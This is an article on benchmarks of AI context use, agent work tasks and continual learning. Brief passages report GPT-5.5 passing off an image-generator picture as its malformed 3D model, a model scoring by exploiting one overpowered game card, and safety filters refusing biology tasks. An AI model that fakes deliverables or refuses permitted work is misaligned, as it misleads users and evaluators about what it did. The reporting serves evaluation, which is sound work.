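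Repeated attempts support the same conclusion. The team ran five models many times on 50 of the tasks and counted how often at least one attempt succeeded. More attempts helped, but much less after the eighth, and the team concluded that repetition mainly helped in borderline cases. A few of the tasks that no attempt solved may be faulty, a possibility Anthropic warns about when a leading model scores zero.

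Strict grading often suits practical work. An assistant that correctly describes Tomas's time zone, his correction and the school run, but then books 14:00, has met most of the criteria and failed at the task. A pass mark of 60% would hide that failure. GPT-5.4 made a comparable mistake with four months of bank statements from a woman who had lost income after an injury and wanted to know which spending habit did most harm to her savings. It correctly identified convenience stores and found the savings goal she wanted to compare the spending with. But all its monthly totals for that spending were wrong, partly because it counted cash withdrawals at the stores as purchases, so they would be a poor basis for planning a house move. It also added speculation that she had asked it to leave out.

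At other times, strict grading penalises a minor mistake. For the team that runs the recipe website, one criterion is that the answer should put delays in bold type. This is fair because the user asked for it, but forgetting it would do much less damage than naming the wrong person as the authority. All-or-nothing grading treats the two mistakes as equal. With a 60% threshold, however, an answer can pass while getting the most important fact wrong. Marking which criteria an answer must meet to be usable, and reporting those separately, would be more informative.

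Format errors similarly make CL-bench scores harder to interpret. They appear in at least 33% of each model's failures on the benchmark, often alongside errors in handling the context. A model can understand a fictional legal system and still fail because it formats its ruling incorrectly. CL-bench Life has far fewer format errors, so its scores measure understanding better.

### Who marks the answers?

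The grader in both benchmarks is also a model, GPT-5.1, which checks each answer against the list of criteria. This is easier than solving the task, because the criteria list what a correct answer should contain. In CL-bench Life, GPT-5.1 is given neither the original context nor the question. CL-bench Life reports that including them made it more likely to depart from its grading instructions. One drawback is that it can't recognise a good answer that the writers of the criteria didn't anticipate.

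The team checked 100 of these gradings by hand and found that more than 90% were right. But most answers fail, so a grader that failed every answer would also be right more than 80% of the time. At exactly 90% accuracy, ten of 100 gradings would be wrong. If the grader had wrongly failed ten good answers, a true score of 29% would appear as 19%. If it had wrongly passed ten bad ones, the true score would be 9%. Even a score of 29% would leave most tasks unsolved.

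Comparing different graders gives somewhat better evidence. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on at least 93% of the answers in every pairing, but two graders who each passed 14% of answers at random would agree on about 76%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was between 0.71 and 0.77, so the graders agree well, though they could make the same mistakes. Their agreement also makes it unlikely that GPT-5.1 greatly favoured other OpenAI models. On CL-bench, where GPT-5.1 was both the grader and the top scorer, Dou and colleagues tried two other companies' models as graders, and each agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90% of the time.

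Neither benchmark includes results for people on the same tasks, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Dou and colleagues say that humans naturally learn from context, but they didn't measure it. They explain that the experts who wrote the material couldn't be fair test subjects, and other people might lack the background to understand it. They suggest giving newcomers to a field a set amount of time to study the material.

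A comparison with people would be easier for *CL-bench Life*, since most adults can follow a group chat about a dinner. It would also show how much of the difficulty comes from the grading. A careful person could probably work out where the book club was meeting, but might make mistakes when adding up four months of shop purchases. If people given the same material and a reasonable amount of time met every criterion on 80% of the tasks, a model's score of 19% would be strong evidence that it is weak at using context. If people managed only 30%, much of the model's apparent weakness would come from tasks that require many separate things at once.

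## How well do AI agents do real work with scattered and conflicting information?

CL-bench includes everything a task needs in the context. At work, an agent usually has to find the facts first. If someone asks it for a sales forecast, it must work out which folders matter, notice that two spreadsheets disagree and decide which one is out of date. On benchmarks that include this search, the best scores range from 3% to more than 60%, depending on the kind of work and how strictly graders mark it.

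### When the prompt contains everything

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, mostly doesn't test whether agents can find the information they need. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) based its tasks on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. They found that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of their work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, describe a typical task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to give a potential client a quote. The agent gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. It has to look up some international standards on the web, but it doesn't have to find the prices among the company's files.

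Experts compare the model's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of tasks on which they judge the model's work at least as good. The top score in February 2026 was 74%. By April, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, but someone has already done part of the job by choosing the input files.

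SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, argued that gathering context is a large part of most real jobs. On 2 November 2026 it released GDPx, a test in which agents work inside simulated workplaces for up to eight hours per task. The tasks come from eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 12%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report.

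In the private-equity exercise, which has about 2,000 files, a fund is buying roughly 62% of a snack company for $880 million. Under30CEO compares the agent to a junior associate who has to dig out the facts. Even a simple calculation could go wrong. If the whole price is for shares, all the company's shares together are worth 880 / 0.62, or about $1.42 billion. Suppose the folder also holds an abandoned draft in which the fund was going to buy 65% for the same price. An agent that used the draft's figure would get $1.35 billion, about $65 million too low, and anything it calculated from that would be wrong too. To avoid the mistake, the agent would have to realise that the draft no longer counts, and the only sign might be an email about a "revised split" in a different folder.

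In finance, only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero. In law, no model did.

The drop from 84.9% to 12% doesn't show how much harder the work becomes when agents have to search, because the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways. A GDPval answer that contains a mistake can still win if the professional's version is worse, whereas GDPx counts only tasks that the agent completes. GDPval's judgements are also fairly noisy, since Under30CEO reports that experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a sample. GDPx also covers different fields and allows for longer work. Running the private-equity task again with only the few relevant files would help show how much of the difficulty comes from searching.

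Anthropic's warning about broken tasks is a reason to treat the zeros with some caution. SemiAnalysis says it accepted only partners whose work passed its quality checks on the first try. But the 14 partners are startups that sell training data to AI companies, so they benefit if models appear to need more of it. SemiAnalysis also believes that safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and a refusal to answer a biology question, for example, doesn't show that a model handles context badly. Without the three fields in which those filters were active, GPT-6 Astra comes first.

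### Projects that last for weeks

AA-Briefcase, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026, requires an agent to follow a project over several weeks. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes four such projects, with 91 tasks in total, in fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. The agent goes through each project in order and produces spreadsheets, presentations and memos from thousands of files, including chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and large data exports.

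The best model at launch, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks, or about three of the 91. The Decoder also reported that on 31 tasks no model met more than half the criteria. The 3% comes from the strictest way of marking. Artificial Analysis bases its main ranking on both the share of criteria a model meets and comparisons between pairs of answers, which judge analysis and presentation.

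A hypothetical example shows how the stronger models could miss details that emerge only from several sources together. A manager wants a memo on last month's revenue, and the sales export gives a total of £410,000. In a meeting three weeks earlier, the team agreed to stop counting free-trial customers who later received refunds. A chat message lists those customers, who account for £60,000 of the total. The correct figure is therefore £350,000, but it isn't in any file. To reach it, the agent has to suspect that the export's total may need adjusting, and nothing in the export indicates that. If the memo gives £410,000, checking it against the export would reveal no mistake. A manager would notice an unusable spreadsheet at once but could easily miss this error.

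When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index of model ability in October, it removed its own version of GDPval and kept AA-Briefcase, which now makes up 15% of the index. In February, Brand and Burnham had already described GDPval as the closest of three work benchmarks to saturation, the point at which scores are too near the top to tell models apart.

One of the other two was *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Fennelly and colleagues, 2026), from the company Mercor. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers created the tasks. The agent works in a file system that deliberately includes duplicates and half-finished projects unrelated to the task. People need about two hours per task, much less than for a GDPval task. Yet the top score in February 2026 was 30%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

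This may be because of the clutter, but there are other explanations. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* counts a task as passed only if the agent meets every criterion in the rubric on a single attempt. The task writers also revised their tasks to make them harder for models. Brand and Burnham suspect that the harness held the models back by giving them 79 tools to manage, many of which were just familiar software with unfamiliar commands.

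### Dinner for four

Agents do much better on everyday errands. For *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) grouped more than 10 million of people's requests to personal assistants into common types and had developers build 100 tasks from these. The typical request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files, such as emails, calendar exports, receipts, chat logs and saved web pages. Some files are out of date, and some are phishing emails. In November 2026, Koc and colleagues tested twelve models in five harnesses, with nine attempts at each task for nearly every pairing of model and harness. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of attempts on average, and GPT-6 Luna did worst, passing 18.8%.

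| Benchmark | What the agent gets | What counts as success | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | A prompt and the input files it needs | Work at least as good as a professional's | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Files and applications, many irrelevant | Every criterion | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | Thousands of files from four long projects | Every criterion | 3% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
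| GDPx | A simulated workplace | Completing the task | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026) |
| ShellBench | Typically 188 files | Every criterion | 62.5% (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) |

The choice of harness made little difference on average, although GPT-6.1 Sol passed only 53.2% of attempts in Claude Code, compared with 61.4% across all five harnesses. Models read 61% more file text in Claude Code than on average, but its mean pass rate was the lowest of the five. Reading more was clearly not enough to raise the scores, but this doesn't prove that extra reading is useless, because harnesses also differ in their instructions and tools.

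In one task, which has 180 files, the agent has to pick a restaurant for Zainab that evening and write a short note. The note must rule out restaurants that almost fit and name the files used to decide on budget and timing. A group chat shows that four people are coming. Priya can't eat shellfish, including shrimp paste, and Nathan can't eat sesame. Zainab leaves Shoreditch at 18:20 and has to be back online by 20:45. The group doesn't want to spend more than usual, which past receipts show is in the mid to high £30s each.

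A web page that Zainab saved in May lists Marlowe Bistro as open until 22:00, but an email from that afternoon says it is closed for a private party. Baan Thai has a table at 19:15, but at its Battersea branch, which is too far away. The nearer branch in Bloomsbury makes its curry paste with shrimp. Cicoria's price of £38 a head looks acceptable until a 13.5% service charge brings it to about £43. That leaves Kesar Kitchen, which has confirmed a table for four and noted both allergies. Zainab also has a £20 voucher for it.

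Agents chose Kesar Kitchen in 522 of 531 attempts, which is impressive given how many records conflict. However, an agent could choose correctly without comparing the alternatives if it found the booking confirmation and Zainab's chat message saying that if a restaurant was already booked, they should use that one.

Even so, only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed only one criterion, which required the note to name the chat, the travel calendar, the receipts, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. Without that criterion, 91% of attempts would have passed. The user asked for the files, so leaving one out is a real fault, but it wouldn't cause anyone to miss dinner.

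Koc and colleagues rescored the whole benchmark without the criteria on naming sources and on out-of-date information, and GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 74.7%. When they removed only the criteria on out-of-date information, the three leading models each gained about 8 percentage points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro gained 14. So old records cause a good share of the failures, especially in weaker models. But some of these criteria also require the answer to point out that a record is obsolete, so an agent that ignored the old record without saying so would fail them.

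### A child to collect

Another ShellBench task is a lot like Nadia's problem with Leo. The agent has to write a text note for an afternoon that includes a work call and a child's school pick-up between 15:45 and 16:10. One criterion requires the plan to keep the pick-up covered, with a backup arranged in time, and to leave out the call if the pick-up remains unresolved. The answer failed this criterion in 422 of 531 attempts (79.5%).

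An answer that never mentions the pick-up also fails, and Koc and colleagues don't report how many of the 422 left it out. The failure rate therefore doesn't show that four out of five plans left a child waiting at the gate. The agent may have missed the pick-up in the files, or found it and judged that it didn't belong in the note. Two other tasks that involve collecting a child had much lower failure rates.

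| Task | What the criterion requires | Attempts that failed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text note | Keep the pick-up covered, with a backup, or skip the work call | 79.5% |
| Oxford itinerary | Reject a train page saved for an earlier trip, and don't keep a non-refundable seat at the expense of a pick-up | 33.9% |
| Clinic reply | Offer no appointment time that clashes with certain work commitments or a family drop-off or pick-up | 16.2% |

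In the clinic task, the agent is choosing a time, so it has an obvious reason to check for clashes, and it can pass without mentioning the child. In the text note, it has to mention the pick-up and make a plan for it. This difference might explain much of the gap, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

The agents clearly used their files in the text-note task. Only 61 attempts failed another of its criteria, which requires the answer to identify an old train journey as superseded and not to plan from old records. At least 361 attempts therefore handled the old records correctly and still failed on the pick-up. An agent can recognise an outdated record by comparing dates or finding a notice of the change, but it has to give some thought to what the afternoon will be like to see that a work call requires a second adult at the school gate.

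The 79.5% figure is also uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the twelve models tested, graded the answers. People who checked a sample of its decisions agreed with 89.9% of them overall, but with only 10 of the 17 failing grades it gave on safety criteria, which include the pick-up. If the same proportion applied to the pick-up, about half of the attempts would actually have failed. Seventeen decisions on various criteria are too few to correct the figure properly, but they suggest that GPT-6.1 Sol was sometimes too harsh.

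The failures in a freight task are harder to excuse because the agent would not have been penalized for saying nothing, yet it recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 40.3% of attempts. In the clinic task, a private calendar entry helps the agent choose an appointment, but the agent must not reveal it in the reply. Across the benchmark, 9.9% of attempts that met every correctness criterion still failed a safety requirement, such as protecting privacy or not paying the wrong bill.

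### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, the third benchmark that Brand and Burnham reviewed, has the clearest upward trend. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for clients on Upwork. The projects took them 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's version is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark was released in October 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%, and by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

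Context probably has little to do with these failures, though the Center for AI Safety doesn't sort them by cause. The agent gets a brief and only the files it needs, and most projects call for images, animations, music or 3D models. One client wanted her engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone. Claude Fable 5's version was far better than those of earlier models, but its crudely rounded prongs still looked unprofessional. In a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was malformed. Both are failures of craft and of handling professional software, and the second is also a kind of faking. The bathroom project does depend partly on context, since the design has to fit a scanned plan, photographs and measurements.

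The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% also reflects better harnesses. Agents in the original tests had one hour per project. The newer ones had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each draft until it had no more objections or the budget ran out. Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project because it costs more to run, while the other two new models had $50. The trend is therefore good evidence that complete systems are improving quickly, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

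The project team also tried replacing the human evaluators with an automated judge, after adjusting it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge credited GPT-5.5 with 17.9% of projects, while the human evaluators credited it with 6.3%. One reason for the gap is that the judge didn't reliably open and inspect the 3D files, which is necessary to catch a faked picture. ShellBench's automated judge has an easier task because it checks one narrow criterion at a time. But it could also accept a memo with the wrong revenue figure if the rubric's writers missed the same conflict between sources as the agent.

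The agents' success rates were about the same or slightly higher on projects that had taken freelancers longer, so length alone doesn't explain why this work is difficult for agents.

### Does progress slow down on messy tasks?

If AI systems could not learn to weigh scattered information, their scores should rise on tidy tasks and stall on messy ones. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, looked for this pattern in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It listed 16 "messiness factors" that could make real work systematically harder than a typical test. For example, the agent may have to seek out information, deal with surroundings that change while it works, avoid irreversible mistakes, coordinate with others in real time, or work without being told how it will be judged. A task scores one point for each factor that applies.

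Agents did worse on messier tasks. Among tasks that would take a person equally long, each additional point of messiness lowered the agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points. But over successive generations of models, success on the messier half of the tasks rose about as fast as on the tidier half, with no sign of a plateau.

This counts against a fixed barrier, at least within the narrow range that METR covered. Most of the tasks involved software or research engineering. The tasks scored 3.2 out of 16 on average, and none scored above 8, whereas the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The models date from early 2025 or before. The factors also combine searching for information with quite different difficulties, such as irreversible mistakes, so a similar trend across all the factors could hide slower progress on searching for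 information.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

Brand and Burnham's main objection to work benchmarks is that the tasks are too self-contained. The agent receives one prompt, works alone and hands in the result, whereas people find out what a client or manager wants by going back and forth with them. The tasks also leave out a company's general policies, usual procedures and strategy, and the benchmark makers remove confidential and personal details, which probably makes the material simpler. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people will delegate more tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking, rather than that an AI can take over a whole job.

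They were writing in February 2026, before AA-Briefcase, GDPx and ShellBench. These newer benchmarks partly answer the objection, since they surround each task with a lot of irrelevant or outdated material. The ShellBench agent still works from a single short request, though, which can understate its ability as well as overstate it. A human assistant who was unsure about Cicoria could ask Zainab whether £43 a head was too much. An agent that has to guess may fail at a task it would have completed if it could ask.

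Agents face a harder problem when relevant facts aren't in any file. Everyone in an office may know that a certain client agrees to every deadline and then misses it, or that the finance director wants to hear bad news by phone. It's difficult to test the use of such knowledge fairly, because graders need something in the files to support the right answer, and a careful reviewer would reject a task that nobody could solve from the material. ShellBench includes only tasks that two senior reviewers independently accepted. This review makes the scores more trustworthy, but a benchmark built this way can reveal very little about how agents cope with unwritten facts.

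Better records would help to some extent. The meeting transcripts in AA-Briefcase, for instance, preserve remarks that would once have been lost after the meeting. An agent can also ask questions if it has a reason to. Nadia's assistant could ask about the entry "Leo 15:30", but it has no similar reason to ask about the client who misses deadlines, because his emails look just like those of a client who meets them. A new employee wouldn't know about him either, but would probably find out after the second missed deadline and allow an extra week for the third.

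## Can AI systems learn an unfamiliar situation while working in it?

A new employee learns not to rely on a client who misses deadlines, but a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed. If the software running the model also starts each task with an empty context, the model will have no record of the missed deadlines and will rely on the client again.

Continual learning means that a model keeps and improves what it learns at work, after training has ended. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), developers rarely update a deployed model's weights because training is expensive, it can damage existing abilities, and every new version needs its own evaluation and safety checks. One model may also serve thousands of firms, and a lesson about one firm's clients could be wrong for another's.

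Engineers therefore mostly leave the weights unchanged and store the experience outside them. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts this as continual learning too. It defines learning as an agent using experience to update its weights, the lasting state of its harness (such as stored files), or both.

### Where to keep the experience

The simplest method is to keep everything in a long context window. The agent can then read each new email in its original wording as soon as it arrives. But if an office produces 40,000 tokens of messages a day, a million-token window fills in 25 working days. Processing all that text also costs money at every step, and LOCA-bench found that clutter can lower performance well before the window is full.

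Retrieval keeps old material outside the window and fetches parts of it when needed. In a common version, the harness splits documents into passages, converts the passages and the current request into vectors, and adds the closest matches to the context. This works for years of email, but the closest passages aren't necessarily the relevant ones. A request to plan a launch with the unreliable client would bring back his emails, and in all of them he agrees to the deadline. No passage records that he is always late, because that is a pattern across many records.

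Retrieving the wrong stored procedure can also be worse than retrieving none. EverMind describes agents that choose a procedure because its wording matches the task, even though it is meant for a different kind of problem. The agents follow it and fail at tasks they would otherwise have got right.

When the context reaches a set length, compaction replaces the earlier part with a summary written by a model. This lets an agent continue a long job, but the model has to write the summary before anyone knows which details will matter. For example, it might leave out a missed deadline that seems trivial until a second one follows. Losses also accumulate. If each compaction kept 90% of the remaining details, only about 35% would be left after ten.

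An agent can also keep notes in files between tasks. A note can record a conclusion that the original emails don't contain, such as "add a week to his dates". It can also be wrong or go out of date. If the client hires a better project manager, the agent will keep adding an unnecessary week until it revises the note.

*Learning on the Job* tested a similar method, in which the system turns feedback into short lessons and retrieves them in later tasks. When the system received the verified solution after each failure, the stronger of the two models improved its success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. That is a large gain without any change to the model's weights, but it required someone to supply the solutions.

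More complex systems don't necessarily have better memory. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which is unrelated to CL-bench, measures how much systems gain from earlier tasks in a sequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first when it learned just from the history in its context. Running the same model in the Claude Code harness cost more and gave the same average gain.

### Updating the weights

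A lesson stored in a model's weights takes up no space in the context and can be used without a search. But training the model on new material can cause catastrophic forgetting, which badly damages what it had learned before.

To see how this happens, suppose a very small model predicts how many days late a client will deliver, using the same number for every client. The number starts at 0, which is right for 50 punctual clients. Training only on a 51st client, who delivers a week late, moves it to 7, and the model now predicts that all 51 will be a week late. Giving each client a separate number would prevent this, but then training on one client would not improve predictions for another. Large networks are somewhere in between. Many facts share the same weights, which helps the networks generalise but also means that training on new facts can make them less accurate on old ones.

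Mixing old examples into the new training can reduce forgetting, as can changing the model less. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites evidence that a model forgets more when an update changes it more. In the paper's own experiments, Qwen3 models were trained on twenty facts, one after another, and tested on how well they could still use the earlier ones. Even when a model no longer used a fact in its answers, training had sometimes left a trace in the probabilities it gave to possible answers. A model may therefore still have some of the knowledge it seems to have lost, but fail to use it.

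*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared learning in context with learning in weights. It tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four settings. In one setting the model fixed bugs in a single code repository, and in another it repaired faulty queries to a financial database. The score for each task counted only attempts made before the model had practised on that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

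Without any learning, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Most of the improvement came from keeping past attempts in the context, which at best raised the success rate to 49.4% without changing the model's weights. Adding weight updates through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, brought it to 51.6%.

The records of the attempts also showed that agents with a history looked up less about their surroundings, presumably because they already knew them, but often skipped inspecting the current task and checking their work. Reinforcement learning partly restored these checks. An office assistant would struggle to learn this way, though, because the agents made 16 parallel attempts at each task in every round, each in a fresh copy of the environment. Once Nadia's assistant has emailed Tomas, it can't undo the email and try another version.

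*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that get only one attempt at each situation. On one adversarial task, weight updates carried over better to later situations than learning in context did, and caused less forgetting. The better method therefore depends on the task, and neither study compared the two on a leading model.

### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether leading models improve with practice when they can keep notes. Earthborne Rangers is a card-based board game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Epoch AI chose it because it requires little spatial reasoning and is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised good play.

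In the standard version, an agent plays the first five days of the game ten times. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it achieves in the better of its last two games, and it has to discover the objectives itself. It gets the rulebook and a tool for looking up cards. The harness compacts the context several times during each game, so the agent has to write down specific details to keep them.

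Early results were poor. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) describes runs in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played 30 games without improving. The biggest problem was fatigue, the game's version of damage. Each point removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty.

Epoch AI's figures fit the formula 24 / (1 + f) for the number of rounds in a day, where a player starts with 24 cards, draws one each round and loses another f to fatigue. An expert loses 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and plays 15 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and played 7.7, not much better than the 5.3 rounds from random play. The agents also tried few different decks, although the strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest.

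Bad notes caused only part of the agents' difficulty. An experienced player's advice raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later, more detailed guide helped more.

At first, the only expert comparison was one experienced player's near-perfect game. In July and August 2026, Epoch AI recruited 15 people through its benchmark team's personal and professional networks, two of whom dropped out early. It paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus bonuses for high scores. The recruits played through a text interface to the same game engine the agents used. Their experience with this and other games varied, so their average score doesn't represent beginners.

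In September, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, which summarises that researcher's reports. The card lets a player avoid much of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. The best human recruit had also used it.

Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure broader learning than finding "one weird trick". A perfect score that depends on one card doesn't show much about how well a model plays the rest of the game. Still, changing a test after a model has beaten it is awkward, especially since finding a powerful card is useful to learn. Epoch AI also checked several other leading models and found that the ban made little difference to them.

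Astra's published score comes from games without the card, while the people played before the card was banned. Since Astra's release, Epoch AI has found that frontier models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human.

A model may score high because it learned from practice or because it started out better. To separate the two, Epoch AI also runs each model with only two games, both scored, and compares the result with its score after eight practice games. In July, scores after practice were either indistinguishable from scores without it or lower. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three. Their weights didn't change between games, so these gains are good evidence that leading models can now learn something from their own notes.

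Generality Labs, an auditing firm that Epoch AI hired, praised the game's design but criticised the benchmark as a measure of continual learning. Its auditors found that agents wrote notes that contained contradictions and were full of anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. They suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction. Epoch AI declined because it wants to know whether models can manage without such help. It accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn.

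Epoch AI's test of a different setup supports the auditors' concern. When it compacted (summarised) the context earlier, GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives, while Claude Fable 5's fell by 11.9. This engineering choice changed scores about as much as eight games of practice did for most frontier models.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an agent in an abstract, turn-based game without giving it the rules. The agent has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by acting. People can solve all of the games. The best score at the March 2026 release was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the foundation's launch paper. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

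Those scores come from the standard harness, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own context management. For Astra, this preserves hidden reasoning from earlier turns and compacts long conversations. The table shows Astra's results at four of its six reasoning levels.

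| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The weights are the same in both columns, and neither harness gives the model the rules. Astra must therefore be able to work them out, and most of its failures on the standard harness probably come from what it lost between turns. A person would also do worse if they forgot all their reasoning after each move and had only brief notes. The standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies' models, but the higher score is a better guide to what a customer could get from the complete system.

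OpenAI had already raised this issue about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that the model scored 7.8% officially but 38.3% when OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, acknowledged that letting companies use different settings could make comparisons unequal, but he considered this acceptable if they clearly report the settings and cost.

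Astra also learned quickly. On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games. This result is evidence that an AI system doesn't always need far more experience than a person to understand something new.

By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses, so that figure shouldn't be compared directly with Astra's 62.7%. Some models that do well on the older ARC puzzles, which show worked examples instead of requiring exploration, still fail on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, for instance, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

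It isn't clear how much of the rise comes from training on similar games. The Decoder noted that Anthropic hadn't explained Opus 5's jump, and suggested targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes. The games are also much more predictable than office work. Their goals are fixed and the same action in the same state always has the same effect, whereas a client may meet one deadline and miss the next for reasons nobody mentions. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

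### Practice in invented offices

Developers can also let agents practise office work before deployment. Real records are hard to get in enough quantity and variety, so *ClawEnvKit* (2026) generates practice environments automatically from written descriptions.

*Claw-Anything* (2026) uses a language model to expand a short profile of an invented person into months of emails, calendar entries, payments and other activity, including irrelevant events and conflicting information. In one kind of task, the calendar looks normal, and the agent will find a conflict only if it checks a chat. Nadia's assistant faces a similar task.

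The researchers generated 2,000 such environments, collected 1,500 successful attempts at the tasks in them, and trained Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model, on those attempts. Its success rate on 200 separate test tasks rose from 9.8% to 33.5%, almost matching GPT-5.5, which scored 34.5% on the same tests in spring 2026. The trained model was still unreliable. It succeeded in all three attempts on only 15.5% of the tasks, up from 2% before training.

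The test tasks involved people who never appeared in the training environments, so the model couldn't have passed by memorising their diaries. But the same generator produced both sets, so the model may partly have learned how this generator hides conflicts. The paper also measures the gain only on its own benchmark. Success rose by 28.4 points on tasks that the agent could do entirely through text commands, but by only 9.4 points on tasks that also required a phone's graphical interface.

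A better test of general skill would be to run the trained model, without further training, in environments from a different generator or, with permission, in real mailboxes. How much of the gain remained would show whether the model had learned habits that apply more broadly or had mainly become familiar with more cases.

Training on a wider range of situations can also teach a general skill. An agent that has learned to check the chat before trusting the calendar can do so even in an office unlike those it practised in. But it has to learn on the job that a particular client misses deadlines, and keep that fact in its context, notes or weights.

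Epoch AI took the flat scores of July 2026 as a sign that models were still fairly limited by their training distributions, and thought focused training could plausibly improve their play. Such training would help with Earthborne Rangers and similar games, but if every new kind of work needed its own round of training, the developers would be doing most of the adapting. Opus 5.5's gain of five objectives came from the model's own practice in the game, so it is more relevant to the critics' claim than the larger-looking gain on *Claw-Anything*.

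## Do people weigh interconnected circumstances better than algorithms do?

Critics who say algorithms are bad at weighing connected circumstances imply that an experienced doctor or judge with the same facts should do better. Psychologists were testing this long before modern machine learning, often with a points system as the algorithm. The points system usually did at least as well as the professionals, even though it can't represent the rule for Leo's school run.

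### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinical and statistical methods of predicting outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would break parole. The clinical method relies on a professional's judgement of the facts, while the statistical method puts them into a formula or table fixed in advance. The statistical method did about as well as the professionals or better in all but one of the studies.

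*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared formulas with professionals at predicting human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, while the professionals did substantially better in 6–16%.

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl report that eight of the 136 studies favoured the professionals. These eight had no subject or type of professional in common. Grove and Meehl attribute the results to chance and to the professionals having more information than the formula. But more information doesn't always help. Grove and colleagues found that professionals did worse relative to formulas when they could also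 draw on an interview.

Statistics about groups can guide decisions about one person, though a common objection is that a doctor treats an individual, not a group. A patient has an excellent reason to have an operation if nine in ten patients like her survive with it and one in ten survive without it, even though she will only go through it once.

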